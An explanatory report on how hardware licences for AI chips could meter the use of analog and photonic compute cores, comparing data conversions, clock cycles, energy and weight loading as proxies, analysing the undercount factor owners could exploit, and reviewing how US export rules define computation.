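# Metering the use of analog and photonic AI cores through converters, weight loading, clocks and energy

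## How a chip licence meters use, and how analog and optical cores compute

In AI governance research, a chip licence is a signed digital message that allows one AI chip a stated amount of use. Once the chip has used up that amount, it stops or slows down until its owner obtains another licence. Proposals for such licences aim to give governments control over who can train and run large AI models, including on smuggled chips. Any such scheme needs a meter, a circuit that records use so that the chip can compare it with the allowance.

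Most of the work in running a neural network is multiplying a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix (a table of numbers, here the network's weights). This work is measured in multiply-accumulates, or MACs. Each MAC multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum, which engineers usually count as two operations. Digital chips carry out MACs in arithmetic units, and a counter beside those units can tally them. An analog core multiplies a vector by a stored matrix using physical quantities such as currents, charges or voltages. A photonic core is an analog core in which light carries the values and optical components apply the weights. Neither has an arithmetic unit whose MACs a counter could tally.

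A meter for such a core therefore has to record something that accompanies the multiplication. The candidates are conversions between digital numbers and analog signals, weight-loading events, cycles of the clock that drives the control logic, and energy draw. Each is a usage proxy, a quantity that a meter records because it cannot count the work directly. With a proxy, an owner may be able to get more work out of each unit charged. The undercount factor is the largest ratio of work done to work charged that an owner can reach.

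### The licence, the meter and the throttling action

Aarne and colleagues, and separately Kulp and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, proposed offline licensing for AI chips. The licence reaches the chip as a small file, so a machine with no network connection can still use it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three core components: a licence that specifies how much computational work the chip may do, a meter that tracks that work, and a throttling action that takes effect without a valid licence. Throttling need not stop the chip completely. The chip could run at reduced capacity or lose a single capability, such as memory transfers. Intel already sells a product that does part of this, Intel On Demand, in which licences unlock functions on chips its customers already have.

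*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) develops the idea into a sequence of checks that a manufacturer could deliver in a firmware update, perhaps within a year. The checks run after secure boot, in which the chip confirms that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. Secure boot comes first because the firmware contains both the licensing code and the regulator's public key, so an owner who could replace the firmware could skip the checks.

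The chip then looks in its non-volatile memory (memory that keeps its contents without power) for a licence, and tests what it finds:

1. The signature must match the message and must come from the regulator's private key. Without that key an owner cannot write a licence that passes.
2. The device ID in the licence must equal the chip's own, so that one licence cannot serve a thousand chips.
3. The licence ID must be larger than any the chip has used before, so that one licence cannot serve the same chip twice.
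4. The allowance must be a reasonable number, which rules out, for example, a negative one.

If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message to request one and does no computation. If one passes, the chip stores the licence ID as used and then adds the allowance to its meter. This order protects the regulator, because if the process is interrupted between the two steps, the owner can lose a licence but never gain a free one. The chip then works normally until the meter counts down to zero, when it halts and checks for another licence. Switching off the power erases any remaining allowance, because saving it securely would require rewritable memory that nobody outside the chip can alter.

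Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, mainly as an indirect measure of time in use. His example licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, on a chip with a 1 GHz clock.

The licence checks depend on well-understood cryptography, secret keys and tamper-resistant memory. The meter is harder to secure. Petrie concedes that attacks on it, for example through the signal wires, are difficult to prevent in general, and that a firmware-only design is open to physical attack, though attacking thousands of chips this way may be expensive. On an analog core, a meter can also measure the wrong quantity accurately, even if nobody has tampered with it.

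### What the existing proposals would count

The first two columns below list seven resources that a meter might track and the kind of workload each would reveal. O'Gara and colleagues adapt this list from Kulp and colleagues. The third column is an inference from how analog cores work, and neither group sorts the list this way.

| Metered resource | Workload it points to | Does it assume countable digital arithmetic? |
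|---|---|---|
| Floating-point arithmetic unit uses | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | Yes |
| Integer arithmetic unit uses | High-speed matrix multiplication | Yes |
| Memory transfer volume | Weights, activations and dataset batches | No, but weights that stay in an array cause no transfers |
| Interconnect transfer volume | Distributed training and inference | No |
| PCIe transfer volume (the link to the host computer) | Model checkpointing, distributed training, dataset batches | No |
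| Joules | Hardware utilisation | No, but the energy per MAC differs |
| Clock cycles | Hardware utilisation | No, but the MACs per cycle differ |

The two rows that fail outright are the ones that come closest to measuring matrix multiplication itself. A direct count of multiply-accumulate operations, another candidate that O'Gara and colleagues quote from Kulp and colleagues, also fails. An analog chip still has some digital arithmetic units for adding up partial results and for the steps between layers of a network. A meter on those units would run, but it would miss nearly all of the multiplication.

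The remaining rows measure use indirectly. Interconnect and PCIe traffic indicate that chips are cooperating or that data is arriving, but give little information about how much a chip computes with that data. Energy and clock cycles also apply to an analog core, but each unit corresponds to a different amount of computation. Weight-loading events are similar to memory transfer volume, but narrower. Data conversions have no counterpart on the list because a digital chip does not convert data in order to multiply.

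Which quantities to meter is unsettled even for digital chips. O'Gara and colleagues list this, and how to meter them securely, among their open research questions.

### One product through an analog memory array

Consider a single matrix-vector product, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs:

y<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> W<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

An analog memory array stores the matrix W in a grid of cells. Each cell holds one weight, or part of one, as an electrical conductance, which is the current that flows through the cell for each volt across it. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) on each row turns one digital input into a voltage and applies it to every cell in that row.

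The multiplication follows from Ohm's law. A cell with conductance G under a voltage V passes a current G × V. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, where their currents add, so the total current from column i is the sum of G<sub>ij</sub>V<sub>j</sub> over all the rows. Suppose a column has two cells, with conductances of 10 and 30 microamperes per volt, and the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The cells pass 2 and 3 microamperes, and the wire carries 5. With 256 rows, 256 multiplications and their addition happen together in the time the current takes to settle, and no circuit stores the individual products.

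An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) then samples the column current and returns a digital number. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers commonly store a signed weight in two cells and subtract one current from the other. Cells and converters also have limited precision. Where a network needs more, the core can use bit slicing: it splits inputs or weights into groups of bits, processes the groups in separate passes or columns, and recombines the results digitally. (A pass is one application of an input vector to an array, giving one vector of sums.)

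The last step is digital accumulation, which combines partial results when a matrix is too large for one array. For example, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has to be cut into 256 blocks, sixteen across and sixteen down, to fit arrays of 256 by 256. Each final output is the digital sum of partial results from sixteen different blocks. A chip with 256 arrays can hold all the blocks at once, while a chip with a single array has to load each block in turn.

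### The same product in light

A photonic core has the same basic structure. Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2024) review ways to build one on a silicon chip in *Photonic-Electronic Integrated Circuits for High-Performance Computing and AI Accelerator*. A laser supplies the light, and modulators driven by DACs encode the inputs onto it. The light then passes through weighting elements to photodetectors, which convert it to current, and ADCs digitise the result.

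One common weighting element is the Mach-Zehnder interferometer, which splits light between two paths, shifts the phase of one against the other, and recombines them. For light entering one port, the share of the power that leaves by one of the two outputs is

(1 − cos Δφ) / 2

where Δφ is the phase difference between the paths. A phase difference of 60 degrees gives a share of one quarter, so the device multiplies whatever enters by 0.25. Changing the phase between 0 and 180 degrees covers every weight from 0 to 1.

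The other common element is the microring resonator, a loop of waveguide (the channel that guides light on a chip) that can be less than 10 micrometres in radius and responds to a narrow band of wavelengths. In the "weight bank" arrangement that Ning and colleagues describe, each input travels on its own wavelength, and a row of rings, each tuned to one wavelength, passes on a set fraction of each input. A single photodetector receives all the wavelengths together. Its current follows their total power, so the detector does the addition, as the column wire does in a memory array. Brightness can't be negative either, so to handle negative numbers a core of this kind can pair detectors and subtract one's output from the other's, or use two identical networks. It can also split inputs and weights into positive and negative parts and map them onto the hardware up to four times, so one signed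 product can take four passes.

Cores that use interference handle positive and negative numbers more easily, because the phase of the light can carry the sign. But before a mesh of interferometers can use an arbitrary weight matrix, a processor must factor the matrix into three simpler ones (a singular value decomposition) and convert the factors into phase settings. For a matrix of only 12 by 12, Ning and colleagues put the time for this at about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

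In all of these designs the weights sit in the hardware and the inputs flow past them. Ning and colleagues also describe a photonic core, designed for the Transformer networks behind current language models, in which both sides of the multiplication arrive fresh. It encodes two vectors, x and y, on the same set of wavelengths, and an optical coupler combines them into x + y and x − y. Photodetectors respond to the square of the light's amplitude, and a balanced pair of them gives the difference:

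(x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy

That difference, summed over the wavelengths, is proportional to the dot product of the two vectors. No block of weights stays fixed in such a core, which matters for any meter that counts weight loading.

### What the digital control logic does

Digital logic controls everything around the analog multiplication, which makes metering conceivable. In a memory array, the control logic selects the rows, triggers the DACs, waits for the currents to settle, triggers the ADCs and sends the results on for accumulation. It also writes the weights. Because cells vary, it usually has to apply a pulse, read the cell back and repeat until the conductance is close enough. The stored values can drift afterwards, so the logic periodically measures the array's output for known inputs and corrects for the error.

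A photonic core needs the same sequencing, with modulators in place of row voltages. How it writes weights, and how fast, depends on what tunes the optical components. Heaters that warm the waveguide are compact and easy to make, but Ning and colleagues put their speed limit at a few hundred kilohertz, and each typically draws on the order of a milliwatt for as long as it holds its setting. Components tuned by electric fields can change billions of times a second. Phase-change materials switch slowly but, like memory cells, keep their state without power.

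Calibration is a greater burden for photonic cores. Even when a trained network's weights never change, the core must be tuned to cancel manufacturing differences between nominally identical components, and microrings are sensitive to small changes in temperature. Interferometer meshes are even harder to calibrate because photodetectors measure brightness directly but phase only indirectly. Calibration complicates metering because it uses the converters, clock and power supply, and rewrites settings, without doing any computation for the owner's model.

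### A reference core for the arithmetic

A hypothetical core allows the four candidate meters to be compared. Its figures are round assumptions or are calculated from them by multiplication. The array has 256 inputs and 256 outputs, so it holds 65,536 weights. Each pass uses one DAC conversion per input and one ADC conversion per output, without bit slicing. The core makes 10 million passes a second under a 1 GHz control clock and uses 20 femtojoules (20 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules) per MAC.

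| Quantity | Per pass | Per second |
|---|---|---|
| MACs | 65,536 | 6.55 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| DAC conversions | 256 | 2.56 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| ADC conversions | 256 | 2.56 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Control-clock cycles | 100 | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Energy | 1.31 nanojoules | 13.1 millijoules |

When the array is full, each conversion of either kind corresponds to 128 MACs, and each clock cycle to about 655. The table has no row for weight loading because it has no natural rate. The core might load one block and use it for a month, or load a new one before every pass. Some designs strongly favour keeping the same weights. For example, the 1.5 milliseconds needed to prepare a 12 by 12 interferometer mesh would be enough time for 15,000 passes.

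One such core performs about 1.3 trillion operations a second, counting two per MAC, which is tiny by the standards of AI regulation. O'Gara and colleagues cite a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The reference core would take about 2.4 million years to reach that total, and a million such cores would take 2.4 years. A chip that interested a regulator would therefore contain a great many arrays, and its meter would have to cover all of them.

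### Hardware and law in 2026

Companies including Lightmatter, Lightelligence and Q.ANT have worked on photonic processors, and others including IBM, EnCharge and Mythic have worked on electronic analog ones. Petrie's main concern is the training of frontier models, so it matters for licensing whether such hardware suits training or only inference (running a finished model). Unlike inference, which can leave the weights in place, training changes them at every step.

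The evidence suggests that photonic cores suit inference better than training, though fast, field-tuned components might make training possible. Ning and colleagues judge heater-tuned components fast enough for inference with static weights, but they describe slow weight rewriting as a bottleneck for large networks. One phase-change device in their review switched more than 1,600 times. It may be able to switch many more times, but a training run that rewrote its weights 100,000 times would need over sixty times that number. Size is another limit, and one of the crossbar arrays they describe measured 4 by 4. The review describes the technology as of 2024 and does not show what any company was selling two years later. A licence could still matter for cores that only run models, since O'Gara and colleagues want licensing to cover deployment as well as development.

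No US law appears to require usage metering on AI chips. The nearest measure, the Chip Security Act, was still a bill in early December 2026, and it concerns where chips go. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March, with provisions on verifying location and reporting suspected diversion (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The committee's text calls for mechanisms that allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). In its cost estimate, the Congressional Budget Office listed on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible forms of these mechanisms (CBO, 2026).

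That definition also covers software, firmware and hardware mechanisms, so a licence that throttled smuggled chips might conceivably fit under it. But according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, the draft bill defers performance throttling and telemetry (remote reporting on a chip's activity) until after a feasibility study, and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. An offline licence ultimately throttles the chip, so it would presumably have to wait for that study.

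Supporters are trying to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill. Huizenga offered a version to the House in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*), and a July news item from Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), said that the Senate's package of amendments would include the Act. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) said Congress was still considering location trackers. It quoted the head of one advocacy group, who gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

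There appears to be no published proposal for metering an analog or photonic core under a licence. Petrie's design and the list from Kulp and colleagues cover digital AI chips. Engineers who write about photonic cores pay close attention to conversions and weight updates, which Ning and colleagues count among the main drains on energy, but these engineers want to reduce them. Reducing them also removes some of the events that a meter could count.

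## What counts as use when a multiplication is not an instruction

A digital processor executes multiplications as instructions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND suggestion to spot AI workloads by comparing the number of multiply-accumulates with the total number of instructions. That test would probably fail on an analog core, because the chip might execute very few multiply instructions even if it ran neural networks all day. On the reference core (the hypothetical 256 by 256 array), one command starts a pass that performs 65,536 multiplications.

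So before choosing a meter, a regulator has to decide what the licence should limit.

### Four meanings of use

The most obvious limit is on the number of multiplications the chip performs. A licence could also weight each multiplication by its precision, so that an 8-bit product counts for more than a 4-bit one. It could instead limit how long the chip is available to its owner, or how many results it produces, such as outputs from the core or answers from a finished model.

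Time is the easiest of these to put into practice. Petrie's allowance of clock cycles is roughly a licence for time, and cloud companies already log chip-hours for billing. Ansari rates monitoring based on such records as deployable today. But available time sets only an upper limit on work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, the number of floating-point operations in a training run, from FLOPS, the number a machine can do each second. It mentions proposed limits of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPS for a cluster and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a training run. A cluster at the speed limit would reach the training limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, but only if it never idled. Real clusters do idle, and a licence for time counts that idle time as use.

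The four meanings of use give different results in hard cases. The table shows the charge for an ordinary full pass and for three harder ones, calculated from the reference core's assumed figures for a single pass with 8-bit inputs and weights.

| What the licence limits | Full array | 246 of 256 rows set to zero | Noise leaves about 4 bits | Output discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | 65,536 | 2,560 or 65,536 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
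| Multiplications × bits | 524,288 | 20,480 or 524,288 | 262,144 or 524,288 | 524,288 |
| Time | 100 ns | 100 ns | 100 ns | 100 ns |
| Outputs delivered | 256 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

If 246 of an array's 256 rows hold only zero weights, only the other ten can affect the result. Whether the 246 rows count as work depends on why they are zero. If the network's layer has only ten inputs, the remaining rows are unused. But training can also produce zero weights, and a digital matrix unit would usually still multiply by them. The array behaves identically in both cases. A meter that counted less work for zeros would have to read the weights or rely on the control logic to report which rows were in use, and the owner may be able to influence that report.

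A noisy core's converters may produce 8-bit numbers even though noise leaves only about 16 distinguishable levels, which 4 bits can express. A licence that charged for the 8 bits on the datasheet would overstate the precision the owner gets, but one based on measured precision would charge less if the core looked noisy when tested.

If the noise is random, averaging four passes gains about one bit of precision, so going from 4 bits to 8 would take 256 passes. If the meter weights each multiplication by its bits, those 256 passes at 4 bits would count as 128 times as much use as a single pass on a core that reaches 8 bits in one pass.

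Bit slicing causes a smaller distortion of the same kind. Splitting an 8-bit input and an 8-bit weight into 4-bit halves replaces one product with four. If the meter counts each product in proportion to the bit length of its inputs, the four small products count as 16 units and the original as 8. Multiplying the two bit lengths together avoids this, because 4 × (4 × 4) equals 8 × 8. Some designers of in-memory chips already report throughput in one-bit operations, which has much the same effect.

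Counting use by results seems better suited to a paid inference service than to a limit on training. It is difficult when the owner discards some outputs, which can happen for innocent reasons such as calibrating the core or filling an incomplete batch. A meter sits at one point in the circuit, and an output that never passes that point may still have been used elsewhere. Training is even harder to meter this way, because nearly all of its outputs are intermediate values and its product is a changed set of weights.

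The number of multiplications is the best of the four meanings of use for comparing meters, because the other three either do not measure the work or depend on facts about precision and purpose that are hard to verify. Here, one MAC is one product that the owner's network requires, including products with zeros that belong to the network but not those from empty rows. A product that the core assembles from several bit slices counts once. A discarded pass counts if it processed the owner's data, but a genuine calibration pass does not. Precision is reported alongside the total as a separate figure.

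### How existing rules define computation

Export-control officials have had trouble with units before. US rules once rated computers by a formula called composite theoretical performance. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the formula did not distinguish between architectures, and arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers relative to collections of simpler processors. Alternatives suggested since 1999 ranged from counting processors to adding memory and interconnect bandwidth, but they had definitional problems too.

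The replacement, adjusted peak performance, is still in the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers these controls, defines it as an adjusted peak rate at which "digital computers" perform floating-point additions and multiplications of 64 bits or more. An analog array performs none of these operations, so it would add nothing to this score no matter how fast it was.

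The agency took nearly the opposite approach when it first restricted AI chips. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the new entry for these chips, ECCN 3A090, covered analog hardware explicitly. Its list of computing units included analog multipliers, memristors and "processing units using photonics or non-linear optics". For digital units, officials multiplied trillions of operations per second by bit length and set the limit at 4,800. For analog units they multiplied by 8, whatever the real precision. That disposes of the noisy core by decree, as it counts as an 8-bit device. (A chip also needed fast links to other chips before the entry applied.)

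The 2022 rule counted 2N − 1 operations each time a unit updated an output from N inputs, and it treated each modifiable weight as an input. Each output of the reference core depends on 256 inputs and 256 weights, so a literal reading makes N equal to 512 and gives 1,023 operations. The conventional count is 511, because the column actually performs 256 multiplications and 255 additions. A chip would have reached the limit with 230 reference cores on the literal reading and 459 on the conventional count.

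A year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials dropped the paragraph on analog units. They presented the rewrite as a simplification, after commenters had pointed out that there were several ways to calculate the old figure. The new measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The bit length is the length of the largest input to the multiplication, and a chip's TPP is the sum over all its processing units. If a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, the dense rate applies, so multiplications by zero count in full. With 8-bit inputs, the reference core has a TPP of about 10.5, so it would take 458 of them to reach 4,800.

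The formula suits an analog core well, because the Bureau of Industry and Security describes a multiply-accumulate as D = A × B + C, which any kind of circuit could compute. The surrounding text is harder to apply to an analog core. As restated in the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the main paragraphs cover chips "having one or more digital processing units" with a high enough TPP. A note then lists in-memory processors among the chips that the entry includes.

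This can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, only the digital units' own performance counts, and the analog array is left out. On the broad reading, any chip with a digital unit qualifies, which covers practically every analog chip, and the total then includes "all processing units". The mention of in-memory processors doesn't settle which reading is right, because some of them compute digitally and the 2022 entry also named them, alongside its separate paragraph for analog units. The removal of that paragraph favours the narrow reading, but the instruction to add up all processing units favours the broad one.

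The ambiguity affects export licensing and chip testing. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 still requires applicants for AI chip export licences to state the chip's TPP. In a January rule on chip exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also made independent testing of a chip's performance specifications a condition. A laboratory testing an analog chip would need to know whether the array counts towards TPP and whose figure for its precision to use.

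AI laws that set training thresholds have a related problem. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. An analog multiplication is not a floating-point operation in the ordinary sense, since a current has no exponent and the numbers on either side of the array are typically integers. California's frontier AI law also counts integer operations. That covers the chip's integer arithmetic units, but it is debatable whether a current through a resistor is an operation on integers.

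Counting only the digital arithmetic could miss nearly all of the operations. Multiplying a vector by the 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix spread over 256 arrays takes about 16.8 million MACs, or 33.6 million operations. The digital logic only adds up sixteen partial results for each of the 4,096 outputs, which takes 61,440 additions, or about one operation in 546.

Developers currently report their own totals, so a company could count the operations in its network's mathematics, whatever kind of circuit performed them. A meter has no access to the mathematics, so its designers have to decide how many multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) to count for each unit it records.

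### The undercount factor

Suppose a meter charges c MACs for every unit it records, where a unit might be a conversion, a clock cycle or a joule. The undercount factor is then

U = max [ MACs performed / (c × units recorded) ]

where the maximum is over everything the owner is able to do. If U is 1, the owner can never get more work than the licence charges for. If U is 4, a training run of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations could appear on the meter as 10<sup>26</sup>.

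The obvious fix is to set c at the physical maximum, the largest number of MACs that can accompany one unit. This removes the undercount, but it overcharges everyone who gets less than the maximum. Let m<sub>max</sub> be the maximum number of MACs per unit and m<sub>typ</sub> the number that an ordinary user gets. The undercount factor is m<sub>max</sub> / c, and the ordinary user's overcharge is c / m<sub>typ</sub>. Multiplying the two gives

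m<sub>max</sub> / m<sub>typ</sub>

and c has disappeared. Choosing c only decides how the regulator divides a fixed amount of error between missing some work and charging for work that nobody did.

For a simple example, let the meter count passes of the reference core, and let the ordinary user's layers fill 128 rows and 128 columns. A full pass performs 65,536 MACs and this user's passes perform 16,384, so the ratio is 4. With c at 65,536, nobody can undercount, but the ordinary user pays four times over. With c at 16,384, the ordinary user pays the right amount, and an owner who fills the array gets four times the work charged. Setting c at 32,768 gives a factor of two each way. (If c falls below m<sub>typ</sub>, the "overcharge" is less than 1 and even the ordinary user pays too little.)

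Raising every allowance to make up for the overcharge doesn't help, because doubling every allowance has the same effect as halving c. A regulator could instead give larger allowances to owners who declare that their workloads fill the array badly, but it would then have to check the declarations. The meter could also charge by the number of rows and columns in use. That would bring m<sub>max</sub> and m<sub>typ</sub> closer together, but it would require trusting the record of how the core was configured.

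The dilemma may be milder for the models that regulators care most about. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix fills its arrays exactly, so a large network can leave almost no cells unused. A layer with 300 inputs and 300 outputs needs four blocks and uses about a third of their cells. If c is at the maximum, the meter therefore overcounts mostly for small networks, whose owners might not need a tight allowance. Some chips avoid part of the waste by pairing an analog array with a smaller digital one and sending each layer to whichever suits its dimensions. A meter on such a chip would have to cover both arrays.

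Charging at the maximum has a precedent in TPP, which is a theoretical peak. A licence that multiplied a chip's TPP by its hours of operation would not undercount use as long as the stated peak was accurate. But the Bureau uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims as the peak, and an owner may be able to run the chip faster than that. For a licence, m<sub>max</sub> has to be the most that the owner could make the hardware do.

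### What the owner can reach

How large U can get depends on the owner's access to the chip. We separate four levels of access, which apply to any of the proxies.

An owner can cause an undercount without special access by picking or reshaping networks so that each metered unit carries as many MACs as possible. The chip runs as sold, so inspectors would find nothing wrong with it. The undercount can't exceed m<sub>max</sub> / c, which was 4 in the example when c matched the ordinary user. It is hard to call this evasion, because honest engineers also fill the arrays to save time and power.

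Undercounting through configuration or calibration requires control over firmware or the settings that the control logic uses. Calibration is the clearest example, since a fair meter might exempt calibration passes. If the exemption has no limit and the owner can label ordinary passes as calibration, the undercount has no limit either. If the meter exempts at most 5% of passes, true use is at most 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, times the metered count. Signed firmware, as in Petrie's design, is the main protection against this kind of tampering. Ansari considers the performance counters on existing chips the weakest basis for a meter, because they were built for debugging and software can reach them through firmware interfaces.

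Board-level changes need physical access to the parts around the chip, such as the power supply, an external clock source or, in some photonic systems, the laser. The size of the undercount depends on how much the meter relies on parts outside the package. If a sensor on the board reads half the true current, an energy meter that uses it undercounts by a factor of two. A meter that takes all its signals from inside the chip is much less exposed to these changes.

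Changing the die means opening the package and altering the circuit. This can hide any amount of use, because a disconnected meter records nothing. But the attack is hard to carry out, since it takes specialised equipment, can destroy the chip, and has to be repeated on every chip. An owner with one chip gains little from it, and an owner with a hundred thousand needs something close to an industrial process.

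The levels a meter has to withstand depend on who owns the chips. Aarne and colleagues distinguish minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Roughly, owners in a minimally adversarial setting have little reason to cheat, so the meter mostly has to be accurate. In a covertly adversarial setting, owners would cheat if they could hide it, so changing boards and dies is risky for them, but choosing workloads and quietly changing the configuration are not. In an openly adversarial setting, which includes smuggled chips, detection doesn't deter them.

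Ansari sorts adversaries by type instead, into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation states. He argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, and need not be absolutely tamper-proof. That seems reasonable for a covertly adversarial owner who expects an inspector to visit. It offers much less against smuggled chips, which no inspector will see. Tamper evidence also would not catch an owner who merely chose a convenient workload, so protection at that level depends entirely on the value of c.

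## Counting data conversions

A conversion meter counts conversions at the edge of the analog core, either where digital inputs become voltages or light, or where the results become digital again.

### The event and where to record it

The meter could count each sample that an ADC takes, each value that a DAC applies to a row, or each completed read-out, in which the core digitises every column of an array for one pass. Counting ADC samples gives the firmest limit on the work done, and it includes partial read-outs. Completed read-outs look simplest to count, since each one represents 65,536 MACs on the reference core, but a core that reads 255 of its 256 columns never completes one, and at least one published design reads only a few columns on many of its passes.

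ADCs already produce the signals that a counter would need. *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst, 2024) describes the successive-approximation converter as the most common type in analog memory arrays. It finds the digital value one bit at a time by comparing the input with a series of trial voltages. In the basic circuit in Analog Devices' *successive approximation ADCs*, a signal on one line starts each conversion and a signal on another marks its end. One such chip, Analog Devices' 12-bit AD7492, has the same two signals, according to its data sheet. When the conversion is complete, the register that controlled the comparisons holds the digital value, as the tutorial *MT-021* explains.

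The AD7492 is a separate component that takes at most 1.25 million samples a second. Converters inside an AI chip run much faster, but they need equivalent internal signals, which a counter could presumably tap. For a sense of scale, *ISAAC* (Shafiee, Nag and colleagues, 2016) models an early and influential design for a complete analog chip that runs image-recognition networks. The chip is built from arrays of 128 by 128 cells. After each pass, 128 sample-and-hold circuits store the column currents, and one ADC converts them in turn while the array begins its next pass.

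The parameters that Shafiee and colleagues list imply 16,128 ADCs on the chip, each taking 1.2 billion samples a second, so together they could make about 19 trillion conversions a second. At that rate, Petrie's example allowance of 10<sup>15</sup> units would last less than a minute if each unit were a conversion. No single counter could follow so many signals directly, so small counters beside the converters would have to send their totals to a central meter.

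The counter could instead sit at the output register, but it would record a different quantity. In ISAAC, eight neighbouring columns hold the parts of one 16-bit weight, and digital logic merges their results. Four arrays make 512 conversions in a cycle, but the logic needs to update at most 64 values in the register. A meter that counted only these finished values would be unaffected by bit slicing, but no fixed number of MACs would correspond to each value, because the digital logic can add any number of partial results into it. The number of MACs per counted result is limited only at the converter.

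### From conversions to multiplications

The argument for counting ADC conversions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every result that the owner can use leaves the core as a digital number.
2. Each such number comes from one or more ADC conversions, and each conversion reads one column for one pass.
3. A column with N rows adds up at most N products in a pass.
4. The core therefore cannot perform more than N MACs for each ADC conversion.

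The regulator can therefore set the meter to count N MACs for every conversion, which prevents the owner from getting more work than the licence allows. Skipping conversions doesn't help the owner, who would lose the results those conversions would have delivered.

The third premise is the most reliable because software cannot add rows to an array. In a photonic core, N is the number of inputs whose light reaches one detector. The premise also holds for photonic cores that receive both vectors anew for each operation, because it does not depend on how the core stores its weights. The other two premises depend on the design. Cores that add up several passes before converting, or that send results on in analog form, do not satisfy them.

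The third premise limits the products that the array performs, but the definition of a MAC used here includes every product in the owner's network, even those with zero weights. A core that skips the zero-weight products can therefore exceed N network MACs per conversion.

To find how many conversions a layer needs, suppose that it has K inputs and L outputs. A column accepts at most N inputs, so the layer needs ⌈K/N⌉ blocks of rows (the brackets mean rounding up). Each of the L outputs needs a column in every block. Storing each weight in S<sub>w</sub> slices multiplies the number of columns by S<sub>w</sub>, and feeding in each input in S<sub>x</sub> slices multiplies the number of passes by S<sub>x</sub>. For one input vector, then,

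conversions = ⌈K/N⌉ × L × S<sub>x</sub> × S<sub>w</sub>

The same vector requires K × L MACs. Dividing one by the other gives

MACs per conversion = K / (⌈K/N⌉ × S<sub>x</sub> × S<sub>w</sub>)

The number of outputs has cancelled out, because the core need not convert columns that it isn't using.

Shafiee and colleagues work through a layer with 256 inputs and 32 outputs, on arrays with 128 rows, using 16 input slices and 8 weight slices. By the formula, this takes 2 × 32 × 16 × 8 = 8,192 conversions. The layer also has 8,192 MACs, so ISAAC converts exactly as often as it multiplies. (It adds a 129th column to each array to total the inputs, which raises the count by less than 1%.)

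### Bit slicing and precision

Without slicing, the reference core performs 256 MACs per ADC conversion when its rows are full. If it splits 8-bit inputs into eight slices and 8-bit weights into four, it needs 32 times as many conversions for the same network and number of multiplications, which leaves 8 MACs per conversion.

Counting each conversion as 256 MACs would therefore overcount the sliced core's work by a factor of 32. Counting it as 8 MACs would be right for the sliced core, but would undercount by a factor of 32 for anyone who could run the core unsliced.

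One possible remedy is to count higher-resolution conversions as more units. Shafiee and colleagues give a formula for the number of bits an ADC needs to capture a column's full sum. It adds the bits in an input slice, the bits in a weight slice and the base-2 logarithm of the number of rows, then subtracts one bit if either slice has only one bit. The unsliced reference core needs 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 bits, and the sliced one needs 1 + 2 + 8 − 1 = 10 bits. If the meter counted each conversion in proportion to these bits, it would record 24 units for the unsliced core and 320 for the sliced one, reducing the spread from 32-fold to about 13-fold.

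In practice, an unsliced core would probably not have 24-bit converters. If it used 8-bit ones and accepted the errors, the charge would be for 8 units against 320, and the difference would grow to 40-fold. An ADC's resolution is also a poor guide to the quality of its results. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025) sets the range of voltages that an ADC covers to suit the sums that actually occur. In simulations of a one-bit product with 256 inputs, this reduced the resolution needed by 3 bits and gave more accurate results than earlier methods. If charges were based on resolution, an owner who made the same improvement would pay less for better results.

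Charging by slice width works better, with the two bit lengths multiplied as before. An unsliced conversion then counts as 64 units and a sliced one as 1 × 2 = 2, so 32 sliced conversions also total 64. The spread disappears as long as the core converts every slice.

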